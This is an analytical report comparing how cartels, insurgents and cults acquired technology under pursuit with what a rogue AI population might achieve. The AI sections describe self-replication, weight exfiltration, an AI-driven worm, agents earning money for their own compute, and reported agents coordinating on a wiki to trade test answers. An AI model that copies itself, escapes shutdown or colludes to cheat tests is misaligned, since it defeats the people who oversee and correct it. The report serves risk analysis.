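# Non-state groups' attempts to acquire advanced technology, and what they suggest about rogue AI

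## The comparison and the terms it needs

Armed and criminal organisations have long tried to acquire technology that governments want to keep to themselves. Drug traffickers have built submarines, insurgents have flown armed drones, and a Japanese cult set out to make weapons of mass destruction. Scholars of terrorism and crime study these attempts to judge what such groups might achieve next. Some writers on AI risk now use the same history as a guide to what AI agents could achieve if they ran without an owner while governments and companies tried to shut them down.

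In this report, a non-state group is an armed or criminal organisation that belongs to no government and operates while one or more governments hunt it. The term excludes lawful companies, which are "non-state" in the ordinary sense, because no government hunts them.

### What a rogue AI population is

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on a great deal of data. Training and running a model both take processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that let it carry out a task over many steps. Since the weights are a file, anyone who has them and enough compute can start a second agent identical to the first.

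A rogue AI population consists of many running copies of AI models that no person or organisation controls and that obtain their own money and computing power. A chatbot that misbehaves on its maker's servers does not qualify, because the maker can switch it off. Agents that a criminal gang runs for profit do not qualify either, because the gang directs them and pays for their computing power.

Several related terms are in use. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses its title term for a system that earns revenue online, spends it on compute and copies itself across cloud platforms. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, uses "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also hold cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Self-replication is a narrower term. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying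 a complete working copy of itself (weights, code and software environment) onto other machines without human supervision. A single agent can do this, but a population also needs the copies to keep covering their own costs.

Such a population could begin with an escape, in which an agent inside a company copies its own weights to outside machines or a thief steals them. It could also begin without an escape, from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Someone could set the model up as an agent, tell it to keep itself going, and leave it unattended. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes a related distinction between people who deploy self-replicating agents on purpose and agents that replicate on their own initiative. It also warns that there is no single off switch once an agent has left its original machines and started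 to copy itself.

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from a 2024 forum debate on self-replicating AI, supposes that a suitable chip rents for $1 an hour. The question is then whether an agent can consistently earn that much. An agent that earns less runs out of money and stops. If each agent earns $1.10 an hour, ten of them together can pay for an eleventh, and growth compounds until paid work or chips run short. The post predicts that the number of copies will level off at some point, but suggests that even then the result could resemble an endemic virus.

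Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench to test four abilities that an agent would need to replicate on its own: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing copies on new compute, and staying there for long periods. They ran five of the leading models of the time on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many parts of the process, but none posed a credible threat of completing the whole process. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* singles out identity verification as an obstacle, which makes sense for an agent that has to rent its compute from a cloud provider.

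An agent that breaks into other people's machines does not have to rent computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm from one computer into an isolated virtual network. The worm used a model small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and it spread across machines of different kinds. Individual break-in attempts were unreliable, but no single copy was essential, and the others could keep retrying a difficult target until one got in. An isolated network is probably easier to spread through than the internet, where defenders patch machines and disconnect infected ones. Still, the result weakens any argument that relies on identity checks alone.

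In the summer of 2026, runaway agents got onto the internet and in at least one instance coordinated there, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a Reuters report on thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) sorts the incidents by type. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own confinement, but full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026. A rogue AI population would need either full escape or an open-weight model that makes escape unnecessary, and then a lasting income.

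Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. That is a fair complaint if the word implies rebellion or malice. The definition above concerns only control and resources, whatever the agents' reasons for acting.

### Why improvement matters

A rogue AI population that only kept running would be a nuisance, perhaps a serious one. Much of the worry is about what happens if it also improves, and that improvement has to be measured against a frontier that keeps advancing. The frontier is the best capability that anyone has at a given time, in weapons or in AI. One common measure for AI, from the model-evaluation organisation METR, is the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites METR for a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with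 signs of acceleration, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a more recent doubling time of about four months.

A rogue population's ability to improve itself has to be judged against how fast everyone else improves. Suppose the population starts level with the frontier and then never improves. If the length of the tasks that the best agents can handle doubles every seven months, then after one year the best agents elsewhere can handle tasks a little over three times as long. If it doubles every four months, they can handle tasks eight times as long. The people hunting the population would presumably have those better agents, so the population could improve a good deal in absolute terms and still fall further behind every month.

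### Why cartels, insurgents and cults

Nobody has yet observed a rogue AI population, so evidence about one has to come from other cases. Non-state groups are a natural comparison because they work under handicaps that a rogue AI population would also start with. Security forces hunt them. They have no legal standing, so they cannot sign a contract in their own name or sue a supplier who cheats them. They also have to find their own money and supplies, and hide both.

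A drug cartel and a religious cult can reasonably be treated as the same sort of thing for some purposes, though not all. There is precedent for comparing such different groups. Bastrup-Birk's *Shadow orders* compares a branch of the Italian mafia, the core of al-Qaeda and the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, as clandestine actors that all challenge the authority of the state. That study concerns political power. For technology, the shared condition is more practical, since it is hard to develop anything in a workshop that police or soldiers may soon raid, whatever the group believes.

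Biology offers a rival comparison. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) likens rogue AI to an invasive species, and the 2024 forum post likened it to an endemic virus. Biology is a good guide to how things spread and why the last few survivors are so hard to remove. It is much less useful on technology, because invasive species don't hire engineers, set up front companies or copy a rival's design, as non-state groups have done. The comparison with human groups also has gaps, most obviously that a cartel cannot copy its best engineer the way an AI could copy itself.

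### Five routes of acquisition

A group can come by a technology in five ways, and many groups use more than one.

- Gift: a government or another group hands the technology over. Ansar Allah, the Yemeni movement better known as the Houthis, owes its advanced drones to its ties with Iran.
- Purchase: the group buys it, openly or through intermediaries. Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that held large parts of Iraq and Syria, used front companies to buy drone parts.
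- Theft or capture: the group takes it. Islamic State made use of universities in the territory it had seized when it was developing chemical weapons.
- Adapting civilian goods: the group changes a product made for ordinary customers. Islamic State turned shop-bought drones into weapons.
- Own development: the group designs and builds the thing itself. The FARC worked on submarines for carrying cocaine.

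The examples from Yemen, Iraq and Syria come from *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026), a study of how armed groups took up drones. Adaptation depends on dual-use goods, products sold for civilian use that can also be used in a weapon or a crime. Each route has a rough counterpart for software agents. A sympathiser could donate compute, or the agents could rent it. They could steal the weights of a newer model, retrain an open-weight one, or try to train a better model from scratch.

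Adapting a technology is different from originating one, which means making something that nobody has made before. The usual term in the literature, "innovation", covers both. Dass uses a definition from the terrorism scholar Adam Dolnik, under which a group innovates when it takes up a tactic or technology that it has not used before. By that definition, a group's first armed quadcopter is an innovation, even though a commercial firm did nearly all of the engineering. Dass finds that terrorist groups rarely originate technologies, and mostly improvise, adapt, adopt or imitate.

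Other studies of the record tend to agree. *Islamic State and Technology*, a literature review, describes terrorist groups' main strength as the inventive use of simple, easily accessible technology rather than advanced technology. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, call such groups "deadly early adopters", which implies that they use technology others have invented.

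One rough test is to ask what would remain of a group's programme if the civilian product were no longer sold. Islamic State would have had no drones to modify. A group's own development passes this test more easily, but developing a technology is not the same as originating it. Traffickers have built submarines in jungle yards, but navies had worked out how submarines function about a century earlier. The corresponding gap in AI is between retraining a model that somebody else has published and producing one better than any that exists.

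Ackerman (2016) calls the more ambitious projects complex engineering efforts. He introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Security* on them, *Designing Danger* (2016), which covers Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear and chemical programmes, the FARC's submarines, the Mexican cartel Los Zetas' private radio network, Hamas's tunnels, and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A working definition that fits all of these is a sustained project in which a group commits specialists, money and time to making a demanding technical system work, when it cannot get a finished one ready to use. Flying an unmodified drone falls outside that definition. Such efforts can succeed. In the issue's closing article, Ackerman credits some hunted groups with "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", but warns that success is not guaranteed.

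### Surviving, doing serious harm, catching up

Arguments about rogue AI often fail to distinguish between three outcomes. Surviving means that the group or AI population is still operating after years of pursuit. Doing serious harm means killing many people or causing damage too large for a government to ignore. Catching up with the frontier means matching anyone's best capability. For non-state groups, that would mean state-level high technology: systems that so far only states, or firms working lawfully under them, have designed and produced, such as nuclear weapons, combat jets and advanced chips.

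The Afghan Taliban survived and did very serious harm without designing or producing any weapon near the technological frontier. The United States and its allies drove them from power in 2001 and fought them for twenty years, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. Much of the damage they did during the war came from improvised bombs, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Future of Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices* describes as easy to make and difficult to combat.

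The opposite mistake is to treat survival as if it decided the outcome. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players discovered that an AI had gone rogue and, over a few months, shut it down across the world. By then a copy was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed afterwards that they had lost. That judgment reflects what the players found plausible, and it concerned an AI that was already a superintelligence. An AI population that started behind the frontier, on a few computers and under pursuit, would first have to catch up.

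### The cases

The table lists the main cases, with the route that mattered most in each. Ransomware groups, in the last row, are criminals who lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson, 2016) covers the radio network. Periods are approximate because clandestine groups do not announce when a project starts. The known cases probably make success look more common than it was, because a project that a group gave up early and in secret leaves little to study.

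| Group | Technology | Period | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian drug traffickers, including the FARC | Submarines and semi-submersible boats | 1990s to the present | Own development |
| Los Zetas | Private radio network | 2000s to early 2010s | Adapting civilian goods |
| Islamic State | Armed drones | From 2014 | Adapting civilian goods |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Early 1990s to 1995 | Own development |
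| Tamil Tigers (Sri Lanka) | Conventional arms, boats and light aircraft | 1980s to 2009 | Purchase |
| Ansar Allah and Hezbollah | Missiles and drones | 2000s to the present | Gift |
| Provisional IRA; insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan | Improvised bombs | 1970s to 2010s | Adapting civilian goods |
| Ransomware groups | Malicious software for extortion | Late 2010s to the present | Own development |

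## How drug traffickers improved their submarines under pursuit

Colombian traffickers have been developing vessels to carry cocaine past navies and coast guards for more than thirty years. Most of their progress has come from small changes to a design that already worked, usually prompted by losses. They have occasionally set the working design aside to try to build something far more capable, but this has served them much less well than the small changes.

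Most "narco-submarines" cannot fully submerge. The most common kind is the low-profile vessel, a sealed boat that sits so deep in the water that little more than a small cabin and some pipes show. Officials and journalists usually call it a semi-submersible, but strictly that term means a rarer craft that can adjust how deep it runs. Only a fully submersible vessel can travel with its whole hull under water.

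### From speedboats to low-profile vessels

In the 1970s and 1980s traffickers moved cocaine north in small planes and "go-fast" boats, open speedboats that carried a tonne or two and outran most patrol craft. Better radar and more patrols made both riskier. *Narco-Submarines* (Ramirez and Bunker, 2014), a collection of essays and photographs for a US Army research office, traces the first known response to 1993, when the Colombian navy found a wood and fibreglass craft near the island of San Andrés. It was about seven metres long, carried one or two tonnes (accounts differ) and travelled at less than ten miles an hour. Most of it ran below the surface, but an aircrew could still see it.

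The type became common only after 2005. In late 2006 the US Coast Guard stopped one off Costa Rica carrying about three tonnes of cocaine. Captain Mark Morris, a US naval officer then working with the Colombian navy, writes in the collection that afterwards these vessels "seemed to be everywhere". By 2009 the American task force that tracks smuggling in the region was detecting as many as 60 trips a year, which moved up to 330 tonnes.

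Aircrews could find these vessels by their wake, radar echo or engine heat, and builders tried to reduce all three. They changed the hull shape to leave less wake, cooled the exhaust and painted the hull to match the local sea. They also made the vessels quick to sink, so that a crew facing arrest could get rid of the evidence. Capacity grew too, from four tonnes in a vessel seized near Buenaventura in 2006 to between eight and ten tonnes in one found on the Guajira Peninsula a year or two later.

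This history was messier than it looks in hindsight. In *Narcosubs*, Guerrero describes many separate groups of builders who competed with each other as well as with the state, and whose vessels differed even when they came from the same yard. Builders probably made some changes more because of a rival's design, or a customer who wanted a bigger load, than because of any seizure. Traffickers also kept using older methods. In 2009 they responded to better detection without improving their technology, by sending out hundreds of small single-engine boats, each with 100 to 200 kilograms of cocaine, which kept to coastal waters where American ships could not stop them. Morris recalls that the vast majority got past.

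### Attempts at a true submarine

As early as 1994 and 1995, Colombian authorities seized two fully submersible craft on the Caribbean coast, and naval sources believed trained engineers had designed them. The first had an estimated range of only 200 nautical miles and probably needed another ship to tow it most of the way. The second was unfinished.

In 2000, police found a much more ambitious submarine at Facatativá, a town near Bogotá, high in the Andes and more than 350 miles from the nearest coast. It was 30 metres long, with a double hull and an estimated cost of $10 million. Ramirez and Bunker's collection gives its planned cargo as 150 to 200 tonnes, which looks far too high. A hull of that size displaces less than 300 tonnes, and the structure, engines and fuel would account for much of that.

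Ten years later, traffickers returned to the idea in a more modest form. In July 2010, Ecuadorian authorities found a 30-metre submarine near the Colombian border that could carry about ten tonnes and dive to an estimated 20 metres. In February 2011, Colombian forces found another at Timbiquí, on the Pacific coast, that could carry eight tonnes and dive to about nine metres. Traffickers built these submarines because patrol aircraft had become good at finding boats on the surface. The submarines ran on diesel engines at the surface and could spend several hours underwater on batteries.

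Ramirez and Bunker found no clear evidence that any fully submersible craft had operated successfully. Jay Bergman, a regional head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), worried that traffickers might already have switched to submarines and be getting through. *Smuggling drugs in submarines* (Otis, 2011) reports his reasons, which were that seizures of semi-submersibles had fallen sharply over two years and that nobody had ever detected a drug submarine under water. The flood of small boats in 2009 explains the fall at least as well. Later seizures also suggest that traffickers had not switched. Seizures reached a near-record level in 2024, and Small Wars Journal's *Under the Radar* (2025), which summarises data from the investigative outlet InSight Crime, describes the vessels as primarily low-profile ones. If submarines had been getting through since 2010, traffickers would have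 had little reason to keep ordering boats that navies could catch.

### Across the Atlantic and without a crew

Traffickers next extended their vessels' range. In November 2019 Spanish police seized a 22-metre fibreglass vessel off Galicia with 3,068 kilograms of cocaine. Three men had taken it nearly 6,500 kilometres from Brazil, former Brazilian police officer Roberto Uchôa writes in *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). They steered by compass and satellite phone, and developed skin sores from fuel vapour and damp. In March 2025 an international operation stopped another vessel carrying 6.6 tonnes of cocaine about 900 kilometres off the Azores. Europe's growing cocaine market attracted the traffickers, and using their own vessels also let them avoid inspections at big container ports.

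In July 2025 the Colombian navy captured an uncrewed vessel in the Caribbean that had a satellite link for remote control. It was empty, probably because its owners were still testing it. RUSI's *Uncrewed and Under the Radar*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, gives it an estimated range of 500 to 800 nautical miles and a payload of 1.5 tonnes. Earlier uncrewed craft, found in Colombia in 2014 and Spain in 2022, could carry at most 200 kilograms over 50 kilometres.

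Removing the crew deprives the police of informants, though it does little to defeat radar. Captured sailors can tell investigators who hired them and where they were going. Removing the crew also frees space for cargo. RUSI calculates that three crew members weigh about as much as 240 kilograms of cocaine, worth about $7 million at the American wholesale price of $30,000 a kilogram.

The uncrewed vessel was an empty prototype with a smaller capacity and a shorter range than existing crewed vessels, so Uchôa's description of it as a paradigm shift seems premature. Its most advanced parts were dual-use goods. Diálogo Américas, a magazine of the US military's Southern Command, quotes a Colombian naval commander as saying that the autopilots on such craft are the same as those on recreational yachts. Colombian estimates put the cost of navigation equipment at less than $6,000. The traffickers'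 own contribution was to combine these products with a hull they already knew how to build.

| Vessel | Payload (tonnes) | Range | Estimated cost | What it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedboats, to the 1990s | 1–2 | About a day's run | Not known | Slow patrol boats |
| San Andrés craft, 1993 | 1–2 | Not known | Not known | Radar and sea patrols |
| Low-profile vessels, from 2007 | Up to 10 | 3,200 km | $0.75m–1m | Radar, heat sensors, lookouts |
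| Timbiquí submarine, 2011 | 8 | 3,200 km | $2m–4m | Aircraft searching the surface |
| Atlantic vessels, from 2019 | 3–9 | 6,500 km or more | Not known | Inspections at container ports |
| Uncrewed vessel, 2025 | 1.5 | 900–1,500 km | $0.1m–1m | Information from captured crews |

In January 2026 the Portuguese navy, air force and police stopped a semi-submersible in a storm about 230 nautical miles from the Azores. It was carrying 8.8 tonnes of cocaine, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA helps stop £710m worth of cocaine entering Europe*. CBS News' *"Narco sub" sinks with drugs on board* reports that this was Portugal's largest cocaine seizure ever and that the vessel later sank in the open sea. Traffickers also kept using the older Pacific route. *Golpe al narco* (Jimenez, 2026) describes a June seizure of more than 2.6 tonnes off Costa Rica, which began with a tip from the DEA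 in Ecuador.

On 12 November the French navy intercepted such a vessel in the Atlantic for the first time. It recovered 146 kilograms of drugs before the craft sank, according to Naval News' *French Navy Intercepts Narco Sub for First Time in Atlantic* (2026), although prosecutors put the cargo at several tonnes. Five days later French forces stopped a second vessel and found no drugs. They still arrested the two crew members because of the vessel's location, its lack of a flag and objects on board, according to The Straits Times' *France's navy intercepts semi-submersible suspected of drug trafficking* (2026). Sinking the cargo protects a crew less than it used to. Colombia, for example, now punishes building or possessing such a vessel with up to 14 years in prison.

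The pursuers have also begun using uncrewed boats. *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role* (Barrett, 2026) describes the US Navy's growing use of them to watch for smugglers. According to a company press release in Seapower Magazine, *Saildrone Voyager Helps Navy Seize $81M in Cocaine* (2026), the boats operate near Panama and the Galápagos, and a new $16.3 million order is meant to keep them there.

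### Who designed and built them

Guerrero used Colombian extradition rulings and police and military reports to reconstruct how one submarine-building organisation worked. It was closer to a contractor than to the popular picture of a cartel boss with a staff of naval engineers. Builders were often independent of the cocaine's owners. One builder offered prospective customers blueprints, a choice of launch sites and an account of the vessels he had already delivered.

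The head of the organisation provided most of the money but did no building. A chief builder under him ran two yards, one on Colombia's southern Pacific coast and one in Ecuador. A mechanical engineer handled the steering and hatches, while carpenters and fibreglass workers, some of whom moved between the yards, did most of the other work. The man who sold them the fibreglass also checked that the hull was watertight. Hired crewmen then tested the vessel and told the builders what was wrong with it. Such an organisation needs a few trained people and many who know how to make fishing boats.

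Most of these people joined for the money. Otis interviewed a fishing captain who had earned $300,000 a trip taking semi-submersibles to Mexico and turned down $500,000 for another trip. Uchôa reports that networks also kidnapped naval engineers and forced them to work.

Ramirez (2014), in *Colombian Cartel Tactical Note #1*, says that traffickers hired Russian engineers, and cites the Facatativá submarine as the example. In another account, the drug lord Pablo Escobar got the idea from a James Bond film and hired a Russian and an Englishman, while his brother handled the wiring. Guerrero traces this story to the brother's memoir and suspects that the truth is "more prosaic". Russians may well have worked on the Facatativá design, but that submarine never reached the sea. The vessels that did carry cocaine by the tonne came out of the fibreglass boatbuilding tradition of Colombia's Pacific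 coast, so any foreign expertise the traffickers bought was of little use to them.

The role of the FARC, the guerrilla army, is harder to settle. Jacome (2016) credits it with a deliberate programme that went from disposable speedboats to reusable submarines able to carry more than ten tonnes. START, the terrorism research centre where Jacome worked, sums up the study's explanation as money, people, influence, safe havens and a culture of learning. *A Maritime Threat Assessment of Sea Based Criminal Organizations and Terrorist Operations* quotes a stronger claim by US congressman Ted Poe, who told the House of Representatives in 2011 that the FARC made the submarines.

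*The Semi-Submersible Network* (Hernandez, Galeano and Escobar, 2012), a thesis by two American army officers and a Colombian marine, describes a looser arrangement, a network of FARC units and criminal gangs along the Pacific coast. That fits better with the independent builders Guerrero describes. It also fits what happened after the FARC made peace in 2016. Stryker's *Narcosubmarines* reports that more than 7,000 former fighters had entered reintegration camps within about a year. If the designs had depended on the FARC's own engineers, progress should have stalled then. Instead, vessels began to cross the Atlantic, and Colombian authorities attributed the uncrewed craft of 2025 to a different group, the Clan del Golfo. Some FARC units refused the peace deal, so the test is imperfect, but the guerrillas probably contributed mainly money and control of territory.

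Submarine builders need a place where they can work and test for months without a raid. In the 1990s, traffickers built submersibles in town workshops and had to truck them to the shore. From about 2005, they moved the yards into the mangrove swamps along the coast from northern Ecuador to Panama, where trees hid the work from aircraft and finished vessels could reach the ocean by river.

The yards were only partly safe. By 2013 the Colombian navy had found 22 of them, and Hernandez and colleagues think the growing presence of security forces was pushing the builders north towards Panama and south into Ecuador. But the owners of a yard in a swamp can replace almost everything in it, whereas the raid at Facatativá ended a $10 million project.

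### Why heavy losses did not stop the trade

A simple calculation shows how much interception the business can absorb. Let V be the price the cargo will fetch, K what it cost the traffickers, C the cost of the vessel, which they usually sink after one voyage, and p the chance that the trip fails. They spend K + C whatever happens and receive V only if the cargo arrives. On average a trip pays if

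(1 − p)V > K + C

or, put another way, if p is below 1 − (K + C)/V. Suppose that V is $100 million, K is $10 million and C is $2 million. The trip then pays until p reaches 88%. The traffickers could lose seven vessels out of every eight and still make a little money.

These numbers are illustrative but plausible. At RUSI's wholesale price, $100 million buys about 3.3 tonnes, close to the load that reached Galicia in 2019. The $2 million figure is the upper end of Uchôa's range for a vessel. K is an assumption. V may be too high, because traffickers who hand the cargo over in Central America or Mexico do not collect the full American price. If they got only $40 million, the break-even point would drop to 70%.

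Actual losses seem to have been much lower. By 2012 the American task force had documented 214 trips and disrupted 45, or 21%, and other official estimates put interceptions between 20% and 25%. Undetected voyages would make the true interception rate lower, though vessels that sank in bad weather would add to total losses. At a 21% loss rate, the average profit in the first example is $67 million a trip.

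The same calculation explains why builders kept making small improvements. With V at $100 million, cutting the chance of loss by one percentage point is worth $1 million a trip, about the price of a low-profile vessel. A better paint scheme or a cooler exhaust could pay for itself in a single trip.

This cushion comes from the high price of cocaine, and other enterprises under pursuit may not have one. The hypothetical AI agent that earns $1.10 for every dollar it spends on compute would lose money if shutdowns cut its income by more than 9%. An agent funded by a very profitable crime could tolerate far larger losses.

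### Why most vessels still ride at the surface

Diesel engines need air, so a vessel running on them has to keep a pipe above the water. To run fully submerged, it needs batteries, which last only hours, while the voyages take a week or more. A true submarine therefore still spends most of its journey near the surface, though it costs more than a vessel that can't fully submerge.

StrategyPage's *Transforming the Colombian Drug Trade With Drone Submarines* says that true submarines cost over $5 million and took several years to build, compared with about $2 million and a year for a semi-submersible, and that they were not enough of an improvement to justify the extra money and time. The extra money alone can't explain this, because with $100 million at stake, another $3 million is worth paying for any vessel that lowers the chance of loss by more than three percentage points.

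Build time is a better explanation. Suppose a submarine takes three years to build and a semi-submersible takes one. In three years, a yard could send out three semi-submersibles and, at a 25% loss rate, expect to make $189 million from them. A submarine with the same payload would need three voyages to earn more than that, even if it was never caught, and a single raid during the three years of construction could end the project. The build times are uncertain, though. Colombian officials told Otis that the 2011 submarine had taken only several months.

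Skill also limits what traffickers can build. In a chapter for Ramirez and Bunker's collection, Guerrero notes that the fully submersible craft required expert knowledge that is hard to pass on. A coastal boatbuilder already knows most of what it takes to build a low-profile vessel.

The pursuers have not forced the change either. According to American analysis that Morris cites, a ship searching alone with good intelligence about a smuggling trip has a 5% chance of finding the vessel. Adding a helicopter raises the chance to 30%, and adding a patrol aircraft as well raises it to 70%. So a navy that sends all three will usually find a low-profile vessel, but it can rarely spare them. In 2014 the head of US Southern Command told the Senate that he could not pursue 74% of suspected maritime trafficking because he lacked ships and aircraft. While that shortage lasts, traffickers can manage with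 boats that are merely hard to see.

Between 1993 and 2010 the traffickers increased the payload of their vessels at least fivefold and learned to hide them much better, but even their best submarines were far less capable than naval ones. The Ecuadorian craft of 2010 could dive to about 20 metres, roughly the limit of the US Navy's first submarine, which entered service in 1900. German U-boats in the Second World War could go below 200 metres, and some modern submarines without nuclear power can stay underwater for weeks.

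## How Islamic State turned consumer drones into weapons

Traffickers had to build their own submarines because nobody sells one suited to smuggling. Islamic State had an easier start with drones because by 2014 anyone could order a small camera drone that was ready to fly. The group used these drones in Iraq and Syria, first to film and scout and later to drop explosives. For several months in 2017 they were a serious problem for a coalition that included the United States, but the drone campaign had nearly stopped by the end of September.

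### Open and closed technology

In *Power to the People*, the security scholar Cronin (2020) argues that how a technology reaches violent groups depends on who is allowed to have it. A technology is closed when political, social or economic barriers keep most people from getting it, as with nuclear weapons, radar and battleships. It is open when the public can buy it, use it, pass it on and repurpose it. Open technologies also tend to be cheap, and makers and users keep improving them. Consumer drones and open-weight AI models are open in this sense.

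Dynamite is one of Cronin's two main historical cases. Alfred Nobel meant it for industry, and armies found it too unstable for artillery, but anarchists saw that it made a good small bomb. Nobel's patents did little to limit its spread, and competitors eventually sold as many as 125 varieties. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, repeats a finding from Cronin's book that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. Factories and political violence both cluster in industrial regions, though, so the figure may exaggerate how much local supply mattered.

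The other case, the Kalashnikov rifle, began as a closed technology that Soviet leaders kept secret and withheld from North Korea during the Korean War. Later they shared it with allies, and factories opened in China, Egypt and Eastern Europe. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply from Cronin, cites the book's figures that rebels won 34.9% of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. Cronin does not attribute the increase to the rifle alone, and it would be hard to do so because colonial empires were collapsing and the superpowers were arming rebels in the same period.

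If the argument is right, small groups should gain most from open technologies, and often before armies do, because they can try out a new use without a budget or anyone's approval. They should gain much less from closed technologies unless a government shares or loses control of them. They should also mostly adapt products that are already common, rather than the most advanced ones.

Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that low cost, ease of use and the other traits on Cronin's list describe useful products as well as dangerous ones. The objection is fair, and it means no one can use the list to predict which product will become a weapon. Avant also asks why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin replies that it also examines explosives that did not catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. That helps, because a theory based only on successes would be easy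 to fit to the facts.

The argument can still be tested. If openness is what matters, armed groups should have started to succeed with drones when consumer models became widely available, however rich or skilled they were before.

### Twenty years of failure before the market arrived

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues use an "adoption curve" to describe how armed groups take up consumer technology. In the first stage, early adoption, a group tries something new and usually does badly. In the second, iteration, companies improve the product for their ordinary customers, and the group benefits too. In the third, breakthrough, the group's success rate rises sharply. Governments and manufacturers then develop countermeasures, and the two sides compete with no certain winner.

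They date the first stage for drones from 1994, when Aum Shinrikyo tried to use a remote-controlled helicopter in an assassination. The cult had great wealth and well-trained scientists, but the helicopter crashed. In 2002 a network in Virginia bought equipment for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. The seller had promised a range of five miles, but one of the buyers complained in an angry email that reception failed after 200 metres. Good drones existed by 2011, when a Canadian firm supplied some to Libyan rebels, but they cost an estimated $100,000 to $150,000 each.

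In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI launched the Phantom, a factory-tuned four-rotor drone, or quadcopter, that cost less than $2,000. Worldwide sales of commercial drones rose from 128,000 in 2013 to 1.14 million in 2015. Islamic State was using drones to shoot propaganda films by the spring and summer of 2014.

This sequence fits Cronin's argument well. Aum Shinrikyo was better placed than almost any other armed group to develop a drone but failed, while much less specialised groups succeeded once they could buy one. The same thing happened with encrypted messaging. Al-Qaeda released its own encryption program, which was clumsy to use, and Islamic State did better with apps that technology companies were building for everyone.

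Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues say that their curve is not deterministic, and that a group may succeed at its first attempt or never succeed. That makes the model hard to refute, and they fitted it to cases whose outcomes they already knew. The model is more useful as an account of who does the work. In the second stage, the company does most of the engineering, and the group mainly has to keep trying the new versions.

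Such groups are "early adopters" only in comparison with armies. Islamic State's drones caused their first known deaths in October 2016, almost four years after the Phantom went on sale. Hobbyists and film crews had long been using quadcopters by then.

### Buying through front companies

The best-documented buyer was Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who ran a group of technology companies from Wales. *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020), by Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, explains how the business operated. Sujan moved to Raqqa, Islamic State's headquarters in Syria, in mid-2014. Orders for drone and surveillance equipment continued in the name of one of his firms, which sold till systems to restaurants and shops. In July 2015 a second company was registered at the same address with two invented directors, because the British company register did not check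 that directors existed. Suppliers who asked technical questions received emailed answers in the names of invented employees.

Suppliers noticed very little. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reconstructs the purchases from evidence in an American terrorism trial. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed the same order with the same company twelve times, for a total of more than $16,000 worth of drone parts. He had them sent to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that Islamic State controlled. Several other shipments went to a mobile phone shop in the same city. According to Conflict Armament Research, the shop also ordered six tonnes of an industrial chemical, but the organisation found no evidence that the shop's owners knew whom they were supplying.

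An FBI agent told Rassler that the group seemed to want much of this equipment for a programme to counter American drones, so it probably had nothing to do with dropping bombs. The quadcopters that investigators later recovered had come through other channels. Conflict Armament Research traced nine of them to seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, none of which had sold to Sujan's network. One of the nine was bought through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated that November, apparently in Britain. It turned up in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards. Among the purchases that have come to light, Rassler counts at least 16 suppliers in at least seven countries.

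An American-led airstrike killed Sujan in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates within days. The drone campaign peaked more than a year later. Spanish police say that Sujan's brother had meanwhile rebuilt the network under another name, and they arrested him in September 2017. A Spanish court later convicted him of sending money to a supporter in the United States for an attack. Consumer drones were on sale all over the world, and a new buyer needed little more than a bank card and a delivery address. Losing the main buyer might have ended the programme if it had depended on a closed technology.

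### Workshops and paperwork

In 2013 an Islamic State ideologue called for local arms factories that would free the group from dealers, according to HSToday, a security news site. The group built the factories but never became independent, and its weapons programme relied heavily on outside supplies until at least 2016. Conflict Armament Research identified more than 50 companies in over 20 countries that had made or distributed goods the group later used. Some of these goods ended up in its weapons within six months of leaving a factory in Europe or Asia.

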